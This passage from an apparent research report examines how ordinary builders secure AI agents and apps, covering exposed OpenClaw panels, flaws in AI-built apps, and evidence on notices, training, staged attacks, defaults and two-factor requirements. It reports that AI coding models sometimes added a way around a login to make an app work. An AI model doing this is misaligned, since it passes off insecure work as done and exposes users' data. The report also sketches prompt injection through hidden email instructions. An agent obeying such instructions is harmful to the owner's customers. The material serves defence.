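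The project's record supports Censys's account for ordinary installations. A GitLab advisory on versions up to 2026.2.9, a range that spans the weeks of the early counts, lists local-only access as the default. A change to OpenClaw's docs, preserved in a copy from March, lists the same default and includes a warning never to expose the panel to the public internet. The release notes for version 2026.1.29 mention stronger security warnings during setup. Someone who installed OpenClaw on a normal computer in February and left the settings alone wouldn't have appeared in any of the counts.

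Containers work differently, which probably explains the conflicting reports. A container runs a program apart from the rest of the machine, and Docker is a common tool for running containers. Inside a container, "this machine only" means the container only, so the owner can't open the panel even from the same computer. According to one edition of OpenClaw's settings guide, the default stays local in containers, and owners should widen it if they can't get in. In an undated copy of OpenClaw's Docker instructions, the wider setting is the default. The autumn 2026 text of OpenClaw's *Security* confirms that containers get the wider setting and calls this exception deliberate.

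Even the wider setting doesn't put a panel on the internet by itself. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the standalone container opens no path from outside, so the owner or a setup script has to add one. The program also now won't start with the wider setting unless it has a login. According to the same guide, however, connections that Docker lets in can bypass the owner's ordinary firewall rules, so she may think she has blocked the panel when it is still exposed.

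This matters for judging the owners, because running an agent in a container is a form of isolation. An owner who tried to protect herself this way could end up with a more exposed panel than one who took no precautions. Her mistake would have been to trust the instructions.

Most exposed installations seem to have been on rented servers. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* examined 17,470 exposed installations and found 98.6% on cloud or hosting companies' networks, which suggests people had set them up as servers on purpose. The owner of a rented server has to reach the panel from somewhere else, as the shop owner does from her phone. The quickest way to allow this is to open the panel to everyone, but a secure tunnel takes more skill.

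The OpenClaw counts reflect some mix of owners who opened the panel for convenience, owners who followed container instructions, and owners who didn't understand what they had opened. They aren't evidence that tens of thousands of people ignored a dangerous default on their own computers. None of the counts records how each person installed the program, so the size of each group is unknown. The safe default on ordinary computers protects only the panel, and OpenClaw's *Docker* states that sandboxing is off by default.

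CyberDesserts credits publicity and repeated warnings for the fall in the number of exposed panels after the February peak. If that is right, many owners acted before anything had happened to them. But the count would also have fallen if owners had lost interest in a fashionable program, or if they had closed the panel's usual port while the agent kept running on a badly protected machine.

### What OpenClaw users write about security

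Discussions among users give some idea of what they worry about. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July 2026. Two AI models picked out 1,218 that might concern security, and people then read these and kept the 162 that raised a concrete security concern. One was about a single installation that had an exposed panel, no sandbox, passwords stored as plain text and too few logs.

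That is well under 1% of all posts, but the share of users who cared could be higher, because people mostly post when something doesn't work, and an unprotected agent works well. The filter may also have missed some posts. The researchers checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found no security concerns, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.5%, which would be more than 300 of the nearly 24,000 rejected posts.

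Users who did raise a concern usually got practical advice. Akhond and colleagues extracted 543 suggestions from the comments, more than three per post. Most match safeguards that experts recommend, such as narrow permissions and isolation. The study can't show how many of these users followed the advice or whether they had any training.

### Flaws in apps that AI models built

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* searched the code-sharing site GitHub for apps made with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds apps from a conversation. The study kept 9,041 apps in which an AI model had written at least 90% of the code, and chose 200 at random from the 984 web apps that were live on the internet. AI models looked for flaws in those 200. Two researchers checked each remaining candidate flaw by hand and counted it only if both agreed that an attacker could exploit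 it.

They confirmed 1,186 flaws and found at least one in 182 of the 200 apps (91%). About two-thirds of the flaws were rated high or critical. The most common type, present in 64% of the apps, was a failure to check whether a visitor is allowed to see or change something. One healthcare provider's site exposed a large amount of customer information this way.

The researchers also traced how each flaw had got into the code.

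| Origin of the flaw | Share of flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the AI model nor the user recognized what security required | 63.4% | The builder is never asked who may see a record |
| Getting the app to work came first | 23.1% | The model adds a way around a login that was causing an error |
| A security task was lost along the way | 13.5% | A note to add the password check later, in an app that went live without it |

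Users had explicitly asked for something unsafe in only nine cases, although the true number may be higher because the researchers could see a request only if it left a trace in the code. Most of the problems came from things nobody had asked for. Similarly, Naiakshina's students seldom protected passwords unless someone told them to. Instructions to make an app ready for real use were among the most effective remedies the researchers tried, but they didn't remove every flaw.

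The study behind the 91% figure had no matching group of apps written by people, so it can't show that AI models write less secure apps than programmers do. A flaw also doesn't mean an app was attacked. Some of the apps may have been demonstrations with no customers and nothing to steal, in which case leaving them unprotected did little harm. But for an app with real customers, such as the healthcare site, a missing check on who can see the records clearly matters.

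### Which findings are about non-specialists

Li and colleagues' experiment is the closest to direct evidence. The 184 of its 303 participants who had no IT or technical job noticed something wrong in about 15% of their tasks. But they were using agents that someone else had set up, so the result measures how well such people supervise an agent, not which safeguards they would choose. The participants as a whole were also unusually educated, with nearly nine in ten holding a university degree, and almost all used AI models at least occasionally.

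The audit of AI-built apps probably includes work by non-specialist builders, but nobody knows how much. The researchers selected apps by how much of the code an AI model had written, so the sample could include apps by both a professional who lets Claude Code write everything and a teacher using Lovable. It is also unclear how many non-specialists are in the OpenClaw counts. Renting a server and running a container on it takes some skill, so the people counted may have been more technical than the average owner.

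Everyone in Wu and colleagues' sample is a developer, as is everyone in the IBM interviews. If people who read code for a living often approve actions without close review, shop owners are unlikely to be much more careful, but they might get far fewer requests and take each one more seriously.

In DSIT's survey, 24% of British businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI had practices in place to manage its security risks. The other 76% include firms that were only considering AI and had nothing to protect yet. "AI" also covers both chatbots that draft letters and agents with access to bank accounts, so the figure gives little indication of how many agents lacked protection. A firm that answered yes might have had anything from a one-line rule to a full set of controls.

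There is better evidence that people without training try to get help. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Pattnaik and others of 435,207 public posts by non-expert users. These users often asked for help and had great difficulty solving their problems without it. The analysis covered security and privacy in general, not agents.

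## Warnings, training and simulated attacks

Unlike someone who asks for help online, the shop owner doesn't suspect that anything is wrong, so other people have to warn her, train her or show her what an attack would do. These measures leave the decision to her. They can work only by changing what she believes or notices, so they won't help if the obstacle is cost or difficulty.

### Telling people that their own systems are exposed

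A notice about someone's own system targets ignorance and optimism bias. The shop owner can easily believe that attackers only break into other people's agents, but this will be harder once someone has sent her the address of her own open control panel.

For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues sent notices like this to the organizations responsible for three kinds of misconfigured machine. Some had industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach, often without a login, much like an exposed agent panel. Others had servers or routers whose firewalls blocked strangers on the older type of internet address but let them in on the newer one. The rest had "amplifiers", machines that attackers were already using to flood other systems with traffic.

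The researchers randomly decided whether to email an organization's listed contact, ask a computer emergency team to pass on the warning, or do nothing. They then scanned the machines every day. They felt obliged to tell everyone about the firewall flaw before a study of it came out, so for that flaw they used the 25 days before the notices as the comparison.

| Who received the warning | Contacts that had fixed a firewall flaw after two days | Contacts that had fixed a control system after two days |
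|---|---|---|
| The organization's own contact, in a detailed email | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| The emergency team in its country | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| The US emergency team, asked to tell the others | 1.4% | 1.0% |

After two weeks, contacts who had received the detailed email were 2.4 times as likely as the comparison group to have fixed at least one machine with the firewall flaw. For control systems, they were three times as likely. But no more than 18% of any group had fixed anything, and many of those had fixed only some of their machines. Sending warnings to the US team worked no better than sending none, and the researchers suspect the team never passed them on.

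Detailed emails produced about 56% more repairs than short ones in the first two days. The gap then narrowed, and it wasn't statistically significant. Emails in German or Dutch did worse than emails in English, perhaps because a translated message from an American university looked like a scam.

Nearly all the extra repairs came within days. From the fifth day, notified contacts fixed the firewall flaw no faster than the comparison group, and a second email had no further effect. But the early repairs lasted through the two weeks of scanning, so a notice that leads to a repair can have a lasting effect even if people forget it.

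None of the notices had a significant effect on amplifiers. The researchers note that operators had heard about this problem many times before and had already ignored the abuse of their machines. Another possible reason is that an amplifier mostly harms strangers, while an open control system endangers its owner. That would fit the cost account, but the three groups differed in too many other ways to test it.

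### Why most notices fail

In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tried to find out at what point notices fail. In early 2017 they chose more than 24,000 websites with one of two problems. Some ran an old version of WordPress, a popular program for building websites. Others had left a folder from Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, open to the public. Anyone who downloads such a folder can reconstruct the site's code and may find passwords or keys in it. The researchers randomly assigned the sites to receive either no notice or one of six kinds of email, and followed the emails with two reminders.

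| After six weeks | Open code folders | Old WordPress versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed without a notice | 13.0% | 14.2% |
| Fixed after a notice | 24.1% | 16.5% |
| Extra repairs per 100 notified sites | 11 | 2 |
| Fixed, among sites where someone opened the full report | 76% | 36% |

All six kinds of email significantly increased repairs to code folders. Each of the six notified groups of WordPress sites also did slightly better than the unnotified group, but only one difference was significant on its own.

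The sender's identity made little difference. Owners of code folders fixed 25.8% of sites whether the email came from a named researcher or from "Vulnerability Notification". They fixed 22.5% when the email also had a digital signature to prove who had sent it, and 20.4% when the first message was a friendly one with no link or technical detail. None of the versions was significantly better than all the others.

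Whether the email reached people mattered more. One version contained an image that recorded when someone opened the email. Of the 1,548 code-folder sites in that group, there were at least 490 where someone opened the email, and at 129 of those someone also read the report. Recipients whose mail went through Google were about a quarter as likely to load the image as those with most other providers, probably because of Google's spam filter.

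Of those 129 sites, 96 fixed the problem. The owners who chose to read the report were probably the ones most willing to act, so the rate might be lower if all owners had to read it. Even among owners who opened the email but not the report, 24% fixed the folder, compared with 13% in the unnotified group.

The researchers later wrote to 360 WordPress owners who had seen the report and done nothing. Only 15 replied. Six saw no need to fix the flaw, some because they planned to give up WordPress. One had forgotten, and one hadn't trusted the message. Others feared that updating would break their add-ons or said they weren't responsible for the site's content. Stock and colleagues accept that leaving a flaw alone can be the right decision, so even a perfect notice wouldn't get every site fixed.

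The shop owner resembles both groups. Her exposed panel, like an open code folder, is a specific mistake that she can correct without replacing anything. But people who use Git usually have some technical skill, while anyone can install WordPress, and her skill is closer to the WordPress owners'. The response of owners like her could therefore fall anywhere between two and 11 extra repairs, or outside that range, since neither group was running agents.

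Someone would also have to find her. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) describes finding reliable contact details as a continuing problem for researchers who want to warn many people at once. An internet scan gives the address of a machine, which may belong to a hosting company, but not the name of the person who rents it. The agent program could avoid this problem by checking its own settings and showing the notice to whoever is using it. This is an inference from the delivery failures in both trials, which relied mainly on email.

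### Messages that pair a danger with a remedy

Psychologists first developed protection motivation theory to explain how people respond to health warnings. According to the theory, people protect themselves when they believe that a danger is serious and could affect them, and that a remedy works, is within their ability and isn't too much trouble. A frightening message with no remedy may only lead people to stop thinking about the subject. Under this theory, a message has to correct a low estimate of the danger and also address the effort and ability that the remedy requires.

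Albayram and colleagues applied these ideas in videos encouraging people to use two-factor authentication. The videos covered the risk, the viewer's ability to set up the protection, and how easy it is to use. According to *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale* (Golla, Ho and colleagues, 2021), this study and similar work by Ackerman either took measurements in a laboratory or asked people what they intended to do. Neither method shows how many viewers would turn on two-factor authentication for their own accounts.

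Golla and colleagues varied the message that invited Facebook users to turn on two-factor authentication and counted how many clicked to enable it. Their experiments had an average of 622,419 participants each.

| Change to the message | Relative increase in clicks |
|---|---|
| Stressing the user's own responsibility for security | More than 30% |
| Explaining how two-factor authentication works | Nearly 30% |
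| Adding the user's name | 26.5% |
| Blocking the screen until the user responds | More than 20% |
| Highlighting the safer choice and adding a button that commits the user to a later action | More than 10% |

These are relative increases, so their practical value depends on the starting point. If 2% of users click on an ordinary message, a 30% increase raises that to 2.6%, or six more people per thousand. If 20% click, the same increase adds sixty per thousand. Either increase would be useful to a company with a billion users, but the smaller one still leaves nearly everyone unprotected. Users who click must also complete the setup and leave it switched on.

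The responsibility result is relevant to builders who assume the company behind their agent has taken care of security. Telling the shop owner that nobody else limits what her agent can send might correct that assumption, though this is an inference from Facebook users. A company could also use such a message to shift blame for its own poor design. Golla and colleagues stress that they don't consider users solely, or even primarily, responsible for their security.

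A message about agents needs a remedy as specific as two-factor authentication. "An email can make your agent send refunds to a stranger, and you can set a daily limit here" gives the shop owner a step she can take at once, whereas "Beware of prompt injection" leaves her to work out what to do. Under the theory, the more specific message should work better. The Facebook results partly fit this, since explaining how the protection worked increased clicks.

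### Training people to recognize attacks

Training is meant to correct ignorance and lack of skill. The best-studied kind teaches employees to recognize phishing. An employer sends its staff harmless imitation phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link sees a lesson on how to spot the next one.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month study of this method, conducted in 2023 among more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical center. The study used ten different phishing emails. The employer randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

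Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2 percentage points. (Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short* reports that team members gave the figure as 1.7% at a conference.) The employees also took a separate annual security course, and those who had completed it recently were not significantly less likely to click.

Few people received much training. In the median exercise, only 10% of employees clicked the phishing link, so the other 90% saw no lesson. More than half of visits to the lessons ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users formally completed them. At those rates, fewer than 240 of every 10,000 employees would finish a lesson in a typical month. Yet more than 56% of employees clicked at least one phishing link during the study, so people who passed one month's test could still fail a later one.

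Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on later emails. The lessons may have helped them, or careful people may have been more likely to finish. With lessons that people only had to read, those who completed more did worse. The 19% is therefore not a reliable estimate of what training achieves when people take it seriously.

### Why other studies report larger effects

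Many earlier studies were more encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which training helped people identify phishing, and studies by Kumaraguru and colleagues and by Hillman and colleagues in which employees' failure rates fell over time. The studies of employees had no untrained group for comparison, which matters because failure rates can depend heavily on the email. In the Californian study, some emails fooled only 1% or 2% of staff, while others fooled more than 30%. An employer that sent a difficult email in January and an easy one in June could see failures fall from 30% to 2% even if the staff had learned nothing.

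Laboratory participants also know it is a test, and they pay attention to the lesson. Those studies can show that people are able to learn, but not that busy employees will. Siadati and colleagues did find a benefit at a company with 19,000 employees, using a statistical model to allow for differences between emails. Their method is better than a before-and-after comparison but weaker than random assignment.

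Other trials with control groups had results closer to the Californian one. Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference after three rounds of testing. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received training did worse than those who didn't. Their later, smaller study found a slight improvement from training, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing again worked just as well, so the useful part of training may be the reminder.

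People also forget what they learn. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which security quiz scores returned to their starting level within four or five months, and one in which the improvement disappeared after a month.

Phishing training is a fair guide to how well the shop owner would read approval prompts, because both tasks require her to notice one bad message among many good ones. It is a poorer guide to the effect of a lesson on setting up an agent, because if she narrows her agent's permissions during the lesson, they stay narrow even if she later forgets what she learned. This is an inference, and the trials suggest that she has to make the change during the lesson, because she may not follow through once she gets home.

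### Letting the builder see her own agent fail

In a year without attacks, the shop owner notices a safeguard's drawbacks but never sees it prevent anything. A staged attack could give her that experience. Suppose a tester gives a copy of her agent a list of invented customers, then sends it an email with hidden instructions to forward the list. If the agent obeys, she sees it give away a customer list without harming any real customers. She can then restrict the addresses the agent can write to, repeat the test, and see the safeguard stop the attack.

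Simulated phishing tests whether a person is paying attention that day, and she will have to pay attention again the next day. A simulated attack on an AI agent tests how she has set it up, so she has to pay attention only long enough to change the setup.

The test also helps her estimate the probability of a successful attack, which is the chance that someone tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance each year that someone will try to trick her agent and a 20% chance that the agent would obey, which gives the 2% yearly risk in the earlier example. If the agent then obeys four of five staged emails, she might raise her estimate of the chance that it obeys to 80%, and the yearly risk to 8%. The £200 safeguard in that example was worth buying for her own sake at any risk above 6.25%, so the test would change the right decision as well as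 her feelings about it.

But the test doesn't measure how often attackers try. If a dramatic demonstration also leads her to expect an attack every week, she may spend too much on defenses. If her agent passes, the result can lead her to underestimate the risk. Relying on one pass repeats the mistake of relying on a quiet year, because an agent that obeys one hidden instruction in five has an 80% chance of passing a single test and a 33% chance of passing five in a row.

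### A trial of harmless demonstrations

Cetin, Gañán and colleagues (2017), in *Make Notifications Great Again*, ran a trial that resembles a staged test. They looked for nameservers (the machines that direct visitors to the right website) that let anyone change their records. An attacker could use this flaw to send a bank's customers to a fake site. The researchers emailed one group an ordinary notice, and another the same notice with a link to a page where recipients could add a harmless record to their own server and see that it worked. A third group received nothing. The researchers did this three times, writing first to the server operators, then to the owners of the affected websites, and finally to the network companies.

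| Contacted | Fixed without a notice | Fixed after an ordinary notice | Fixed after a notice with a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server operators, after 19 days | 5.0% | 14.2% | 18.4% |
| Website owners, after 19 days | 4.6% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Network companies, after 13 days | 1.9% | 5.8% | 8.1% |

Both kinds of notice led to higher repair rates than no notice, but the notice with the demonstration did not do significantly better than the ordinary one in any round. Across the three rounds combined, the repair rate was 11.6% with the demonstration and 10.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

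This is weak evidence against demonstrations, because few recipients tried one. Only about 12% of the server operators who received the link visited the page, and almost half of the attempts to add a record failed, often because people typed the wrong kind of name. If seeing the demonstration raised a person's chance of fixing the server from 30% to 60%, and 12% of recipients saw it, the overall repair rate would rise by 3.6 points. With about 260 contacts in each group, the researchers could easily have missed an improvement of that size. They would have needed about 1,300 in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 14% repair rate from an 18% one.

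Almost 60% of the operators who visited the page fixed their servers within 19 days, compared with about 10% of those who didn't. Cetin and colleagues think the difference arose mainly because operators who were already willing to act were also more willing to visit the page. The trial is therefore better evidence about the effect of offering a demonstration than about the effect of seeing one. Emailing operators a link to a demonstration on a separate web page isn't enough when the sender is a stranger.

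The trial also found that warning server operators directly worked slightly better than warning the owners of the websites they hosted, with average repair rates of 16% and 11%. The researchers had hoped that website owners, who had more to lose, would complain to the operators as paying customers and get them to act. Telling the shop owner about her open panel might likewise work better than telling her customers, although a customer who has met her may be more persuasive than one who has to contact a hosting company.

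### Saying one will be careful

After their 2026 experiment with compromised agents, Li and colleagues asked participants whether they would be more cautious with agents in future. In two of the three warning groups, more than 90% of those who had noticed an attack said they would. The researchers conclude that experience is a powerful way to learn and propose a "security flight simulator" where people could face attacks safely, as pilots practice handling engine failures.

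That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The 90% figure comes from what participants said at the end of the study about their own future behavior, and the researchers didn't check later whether anyone had become more careful. The study's introduction attributes the result to "deceived users", but it comes from the minority of participants who had noticed something wrong.

After a staged test, then, somebody has to tell the builder what happened. If the shop owner's agent leaks an invented customer's address and she doesn't notice, it will seem to her like another uneventful day. The tester should show her the hidden instruction and the message her agent sent in response, preferably within minutes.

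In the same experiment, participants who had previously had problems with AI, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed something wrong in 9.5% of cases, compared with 5.0% for those who hadn't. Bad experiences may make people more alert, but alert people are also more likely to have noticed AI's mistakes in the past. Even if experience explains the whole difference, the first group still missed about nine attacks in ten.

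A single staged attack might also stop influencing her decisions over time. If people base their choices on a few remembered experiences, as the research on small samples suggests, more frequent tests should influence her more. Suppose the owner decides by recalling six random weeks from the past year. The chance that those weeks include a staged attack is 12% if there was one that year, and about 81% if there was one in each of twelve different weeks. Monthly tests would take more of her time, though, and she might begin to dismiss real attacks as tests. If she responds to the first test by limiting what her agent can do, she has much less need to remember it.

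### A warning, a notice or a staged test for the shop owner

The trials support some comparisons between these measures and leave others to inference.

| Measure | What the shop owner would learn | Closest field evidence | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general warning | Attacks on agents happen, and there are ways to reduce the harm | Golla and colleagues: changes to a message's wording or design increased clicks by roughly 10% to 30% in relative terms | That builders would respond like Facebook users, and would finish setting up the safeguard |
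| A notice about her open panel | Strangers can reach her own agent | Stock and colleagues: 2 to 11 extra repairs per 100 notified sites | That she would respond like the owner of a website |
| A staged attack | Her own agent obeys a stranger's email | Cetin and colleagues: no clear gain from offering a demonstration | That an attack she actually sees would do more than an offer of one |

Randomized trials have compared a specific notice with no notice, and a notice alone with the same notice plus an optional demonstration. None of the trials described here compared a general warning with a specific notice, or involved people who build agents. The Facebook and website figures can't settle whether general warnings or specific notices work better, because one set measures clicks and the other measures repairs. It is still reasonable to expect more from a specific notice, because someone who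 reads a general warning has to find out whether it applies to her and what to do about it, while a good notice includes both answers.

Outsiders can notify her only about weaknesses they can see. Someone scanning the internet can find an open panel, but can't tell that her agent may email the whole customer list to a stranger. For a weakness like that, the realistic options are a general warning or a test that she or her supplier runs from inside. So a staged test is useful even if it is no more persuasive than a notice, because it can reveal a weakness that nobody would otherwise have told her about.

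A trial with builders could measure all three. The researchers would randomly assign owners to a general warning, a notice, a staged attack or nothing, and give everyone who received a message the same instructions for fixing the problem. Three months later they would check the agents' settings rather than rely on the owners' reports. They would also have to count the owners who never opened the message or declined the test, since such people made up most of the sample in the trials of notices.

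Even a fairly successful notice would leave most panels open. If 1,000 shop owners had exposed panels and responded like the owners of the code folders, about 130 would close them within six weeks without a notice, about 110 more would do so because of one, and the other 760 would still be exposed. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, describe the repair rates from large-scale notices as disappointing. They turned to cutting off the vulnerable machine until its owner fixes it, which doesn't depend on persuasion.

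## Defaults, requirements and incentives

Disconnecting a vulnerable machine works even if its owner never reads warnings. Platform companies can also act earlier, by changing the defaults that apply when a builder doesn't think about security.

A default applies unless the user changes it. The shop owner's agent might come with a £100 daily limit on refunds, which she could raise or remove. A requirement is a condition of use. For example, the agent might not send refunds until she had set up two-factor authentication. An incentive leaves the choice to her but changes what she pays, as when a payment company charges lower fees to shops that cap refunds.

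In the test p × L × r > c, a default lowers c because someone else has done the setup. An incentive either lowers c or makes the owner bear more of L. Under a requirement, an owner who refuses the defense also loses the use of the product.

### A free safeguard, then a default one

Microsoft has tried both lowering the price of two-factor authentication and making it the default in its login service for organizations, now called Entra ID. Each customer's administrators decide whether staff need it. In 2023 Microsoft described how use of two-factor authentication had changed over six years.

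| Period | What Microsoft had done | Monthly active users with two-factor authentication |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Promoted it | 0.7% |
| A year after the price change of 2018 | Made it free for every customer | 1.8% |
| After 2019 | Switched it on by default for new tenants | More than 25% |
| 2023 | Began extending the default to existing tenants | Just over 37% |

Making the safeguard free raised adoption by about one percentage point. Administrators still had to learn that it existed, set it up and persuade their colleagues to use it, and turning it on by default removed most of that work. In *Introducing security defaults*, Weinert (2020) wrote for Microsoft that small businesses and individual developers just want the quickest way to get email working or a first application running, and "won't configure security settings until they've been hacked."

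The table probably overstates the default's effect. Microsoft says changes in work during the pandemic contributed to the rise to 25%, and it had no comparison group. The starting point also depends on the measure, since Weinert's most optimistic estimate was that about 9% of organizational users ever encountered a two-factor login. Microsoft also says the default accounted for more than half of two-factor use in 2023, which is a better guide to its effect. That is at least 18 of the 37 percentage points, although some of those customers would have turned on two-factor login anyway.

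More than 80% of new tenants left the default on, as did more than 94% of the existing tenants that received it. Microsoft had chosen existing tenants that had never changed their security settings, so they were unlikely to turn it off. Of the first 60,000 or so new tenants, a few hundred opted out, mostly to use better, more detailed login rules.

The effect on break-ins is less certain. Weinert (2022) reports in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* that organizations with the default had 80% less compromise than organizations overall. Microsoft gave the same figure in 2023, but compared them with organizations that lacked the default. Neither comparison was randomized. Organizations on the default tend to be smaller and simpler, and may be less attractive to attackers. The default also blocks older login methods that don't support two-factor authentication,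 so two-factor authentication itself may account for only part of the difference.

### Requirements at Microsoft, Google and GitHub

Microsoft had more control over its consumer accounts, which people use for Outlook and Xbox. In 2013 it began requiring every account to have a second proof of identity, such as a phone number or another email address. Anyone who hadn't added one after 60 days couldn't log in until they did. Microsoft asked for the proof mainly when a login looked suspicious, so the rule caused most people little day-to-day trouble.

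Microsoft reports that account hacking fell by more than 80% after the change and that customer retention rose by more than 5%, although some teams at the company had feared that users would hate it. The share of people who could recover a forgotten password without help rose from 16% to more than 90%. These are before-and-after figures, and Microsoft was also improving its detection of suspicious logins in the same period.

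Google made two-factor authentication a default for some users and a requirement for others. Fortune (2021) reported that Google planned to enroll 150 million accounts automatically by the end of the year and would require YouTube creators to turn it on by 1 November. Kim (2022) announced in *Making you safer with 2SV* that Google had enrolled more than 150 million people and applied the requirement to more than 2 million creators. Kim also reported that compromised accounts had fallen by 50% "among those users".

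It isn't clear what Google compared the enrolled users with. 9to5Google understood the comparison to be with people who weren't enrolled, while Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* described a drop among those who were, and noted that Google hadn't disclosed the number of compromised accounts. The difference could come from a general fall in attacks if the comparison was over time, or from differences between the people if it was between groups. Google also didn't say what share of its users had the protection beforehand or how many switched it off afterward.

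When GitHub announced in May 2022 that it would require two-factor authentication, about 16.5% of its active users and 6.44% of users of npm, its library of JavaScript components, were using it, according to GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer*. In the previous year, attackers had taken over npm components through developers' accounts that lacked two-factor authentication. Anyone who steals such an account can add malicious code to software that other people install. Much of the harm falls on those people, so developers have less personal reason to prevent it.

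The requirement took effect in stages from March 2023. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who received it that year complied. That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 16.5%, because GitHub began with people whose accounts could do the most damage, and more of them may already have had 2FA. Among all active contributors, uptake rose by a relative 54%. If 16.5% of them had 2FA at the start, the increase would bring the share to only about 25%, so many contributors outside the requirement still went without it.

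GitHub received a third fewer help requests about two-factor authentication, even though more people were using it, and 54% fewer account-recovery requests that needed substantial work by staff. It had redesigned the setup before the rollout and added a check 28 days later, which helped 25% of users correct a mistake or replace a lost second proof before they lost access to their accounts. These results show that a requirement can work smoothly, but GitHub published no figures on compromised accounts, so they don't show how many attacks it prevented.

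Microsoft has since moved from defaults to requirements for some business customers too. Its *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication* says that by March 2025 everyone who logged in to the main control site for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had to give a second proof of identity. That October, Microsoft began extending the requirement to other tools for managing Azure. The announcement cites an earlier estimate that two-factor authentication blocks more than 99.2% of account compromises, but it reports no results from the requirement.

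### Why the reported benefits range from 50% to 99%

That estimate comes from Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, a study by Microsoft staff. Specialists reviewed suspicious activity on business accounts between April and September 2022 and counted the accounts that attackers had broken into. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate how many break-ins the reviews had missed. They put the rate at 1.0071% for accounts without two-factor authentication and 0.0079% for accounts with it, so the reduction was

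1 − 0.0079/1.0071 ≈ 99.2%

The two groups may have differed in other ways. A firm that uses two-factor authentication probably also has better passwords and someone watching for security problems, and this comparison includes the effects of those protections in the estimated benefit of two-factor authentication.

The study's other test largely avoids this problem. Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 accounts with two-factor authentication that attackers had tried to enter using the account's leaked password. The second factor kept attackers out of 98.6% of these accounts. The attackers already had the right password, so good passwords can't explain the result. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, and Microsoft's authentication app in about 1%.

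Google's 50% may be lower because ordinary Google accounts already had some of the same protection. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study in which extra login checks, including two-factor authentication, stopped every automated attack, 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. If Google was already running such checks on suspicious logins, automatic enrollment could prevent only some of the attacks that still got through. Google didn't explain its figure, so this is a guess, but it is a good reason not to assume a new default will deliver the full 99%.

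### What compulsory logins cost

The people who gave the companies' accounts had a reason to present their policies as successes. In *Empirical Measurement of Systemic 2FA Usability* (2020), Reynolds, Samarin and colleagues used login records from the University of Illinois and the University of California, Berkeley, which both made two-factor authentication compulsory in 2018. They estimated that the average person spent about 23 minutes a year on it at Illinois and 16 minutes at Berkeley.

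If the shop owner values her time at £15 an hour, the 23 minutes a year she spends on two-factor authentication cost her less than £6. Suppose half of her 2% yearly risk comes from stolen passwords and two-factor authentication removes nearly all of that half. It would then save her about £40 a year on average, so it is well worth using even if she counts only her own losses. A rule that made her use it would leave her better off, whereas a rule that made her buy the £200 safeguard from the earlier example would mainly benefit her customers.

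Some logins went much worse than the average. More than one in 20 attempts at the two universities failed or ended with the person giving up. Most people recovered in about a minute, but for a fifth of them the next successful login typically came hours or days later. Some of those people may simply have stopped working, which the records can't show. One person told the help desk that they had forgotten why they wanted the page by the time the login worked.

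At Illinois, users made 6,721 requests for help, or about one for every 12 people with an account. In a sample of these requests, about a third concerned setup, and 8% concerned a phone or other device that was lost, broken or out of reach. The shop owner has no help desk, so if her only phone breaks, she may lose a day's orders. A platform that requires a second proof should also make her register a spare.

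Stricter multifactor authentication is more burdensome. *Quantifying costs of enhanced security in multifactor authentication* (Hastings, Moore and colleagues, 2025) studied a university that had let people approve a login by tapping a button on their phone. In 2022 the university began requiring them to type in a two-digit number shown on the login screen. This helps against an attacker who has the password and keeps sending requests in the hope that the owner will tap "approve".

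| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed logins with the phone app, which changed | 10.2% | 17.9% |
| Failed logins with text messages, which didn't change | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time away per login attempt with the phone app | 35 minutes | 81 minutes |
| Average time away per login attempt with text messages | 10 minutes | 24 minutes |

Time away is the gap between a failed login and the next attempt. The averages cover all logins, most of which didn't fail, so the typical gap after a failure was much longer than these averages.

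Failures of text-message logins rose by 2.2 percentage points without any change in procedure, so the new step probably accounts for about 5.5 points of the app's 7.7-point rise, though people who chose text messages may have differed from app users. An agent platform would face the same trade-off if it asked the shop owner to type the recipient's name before a large refund. She could no longer approve the refund without looking, but she would also make mistakes with genuine refunds.

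### Private storage and encrypted websites

Platforms have also changed defaults beyond login settings. Amazon rents out online storage in units called buckets, and for years companies leaked customer records by making a bucket public without realizing it. In 2018 Amazon introduced a setting that blocks public access. Since April 2023 the setting has been on by default for new buckets, so anyone who wants a public bucket has to turn it off. The number of leaks this prevented is unknown, partly because older buckets kept their existing settings.

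Website encryption spread through defaults and incentives. A site needs a certificate to encrypt its traffic, and owners once had to buy one and renew it by hand. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, issues free certificates that software can renew automatically. Many hosting companies then began to set up certificates for their customers. In 2017 Google's Chrome browser started labeling unencrypted pages "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Firefox users loaded about 40% of pages over encrypted connections at the end of 2015, and about 80% by 2020.

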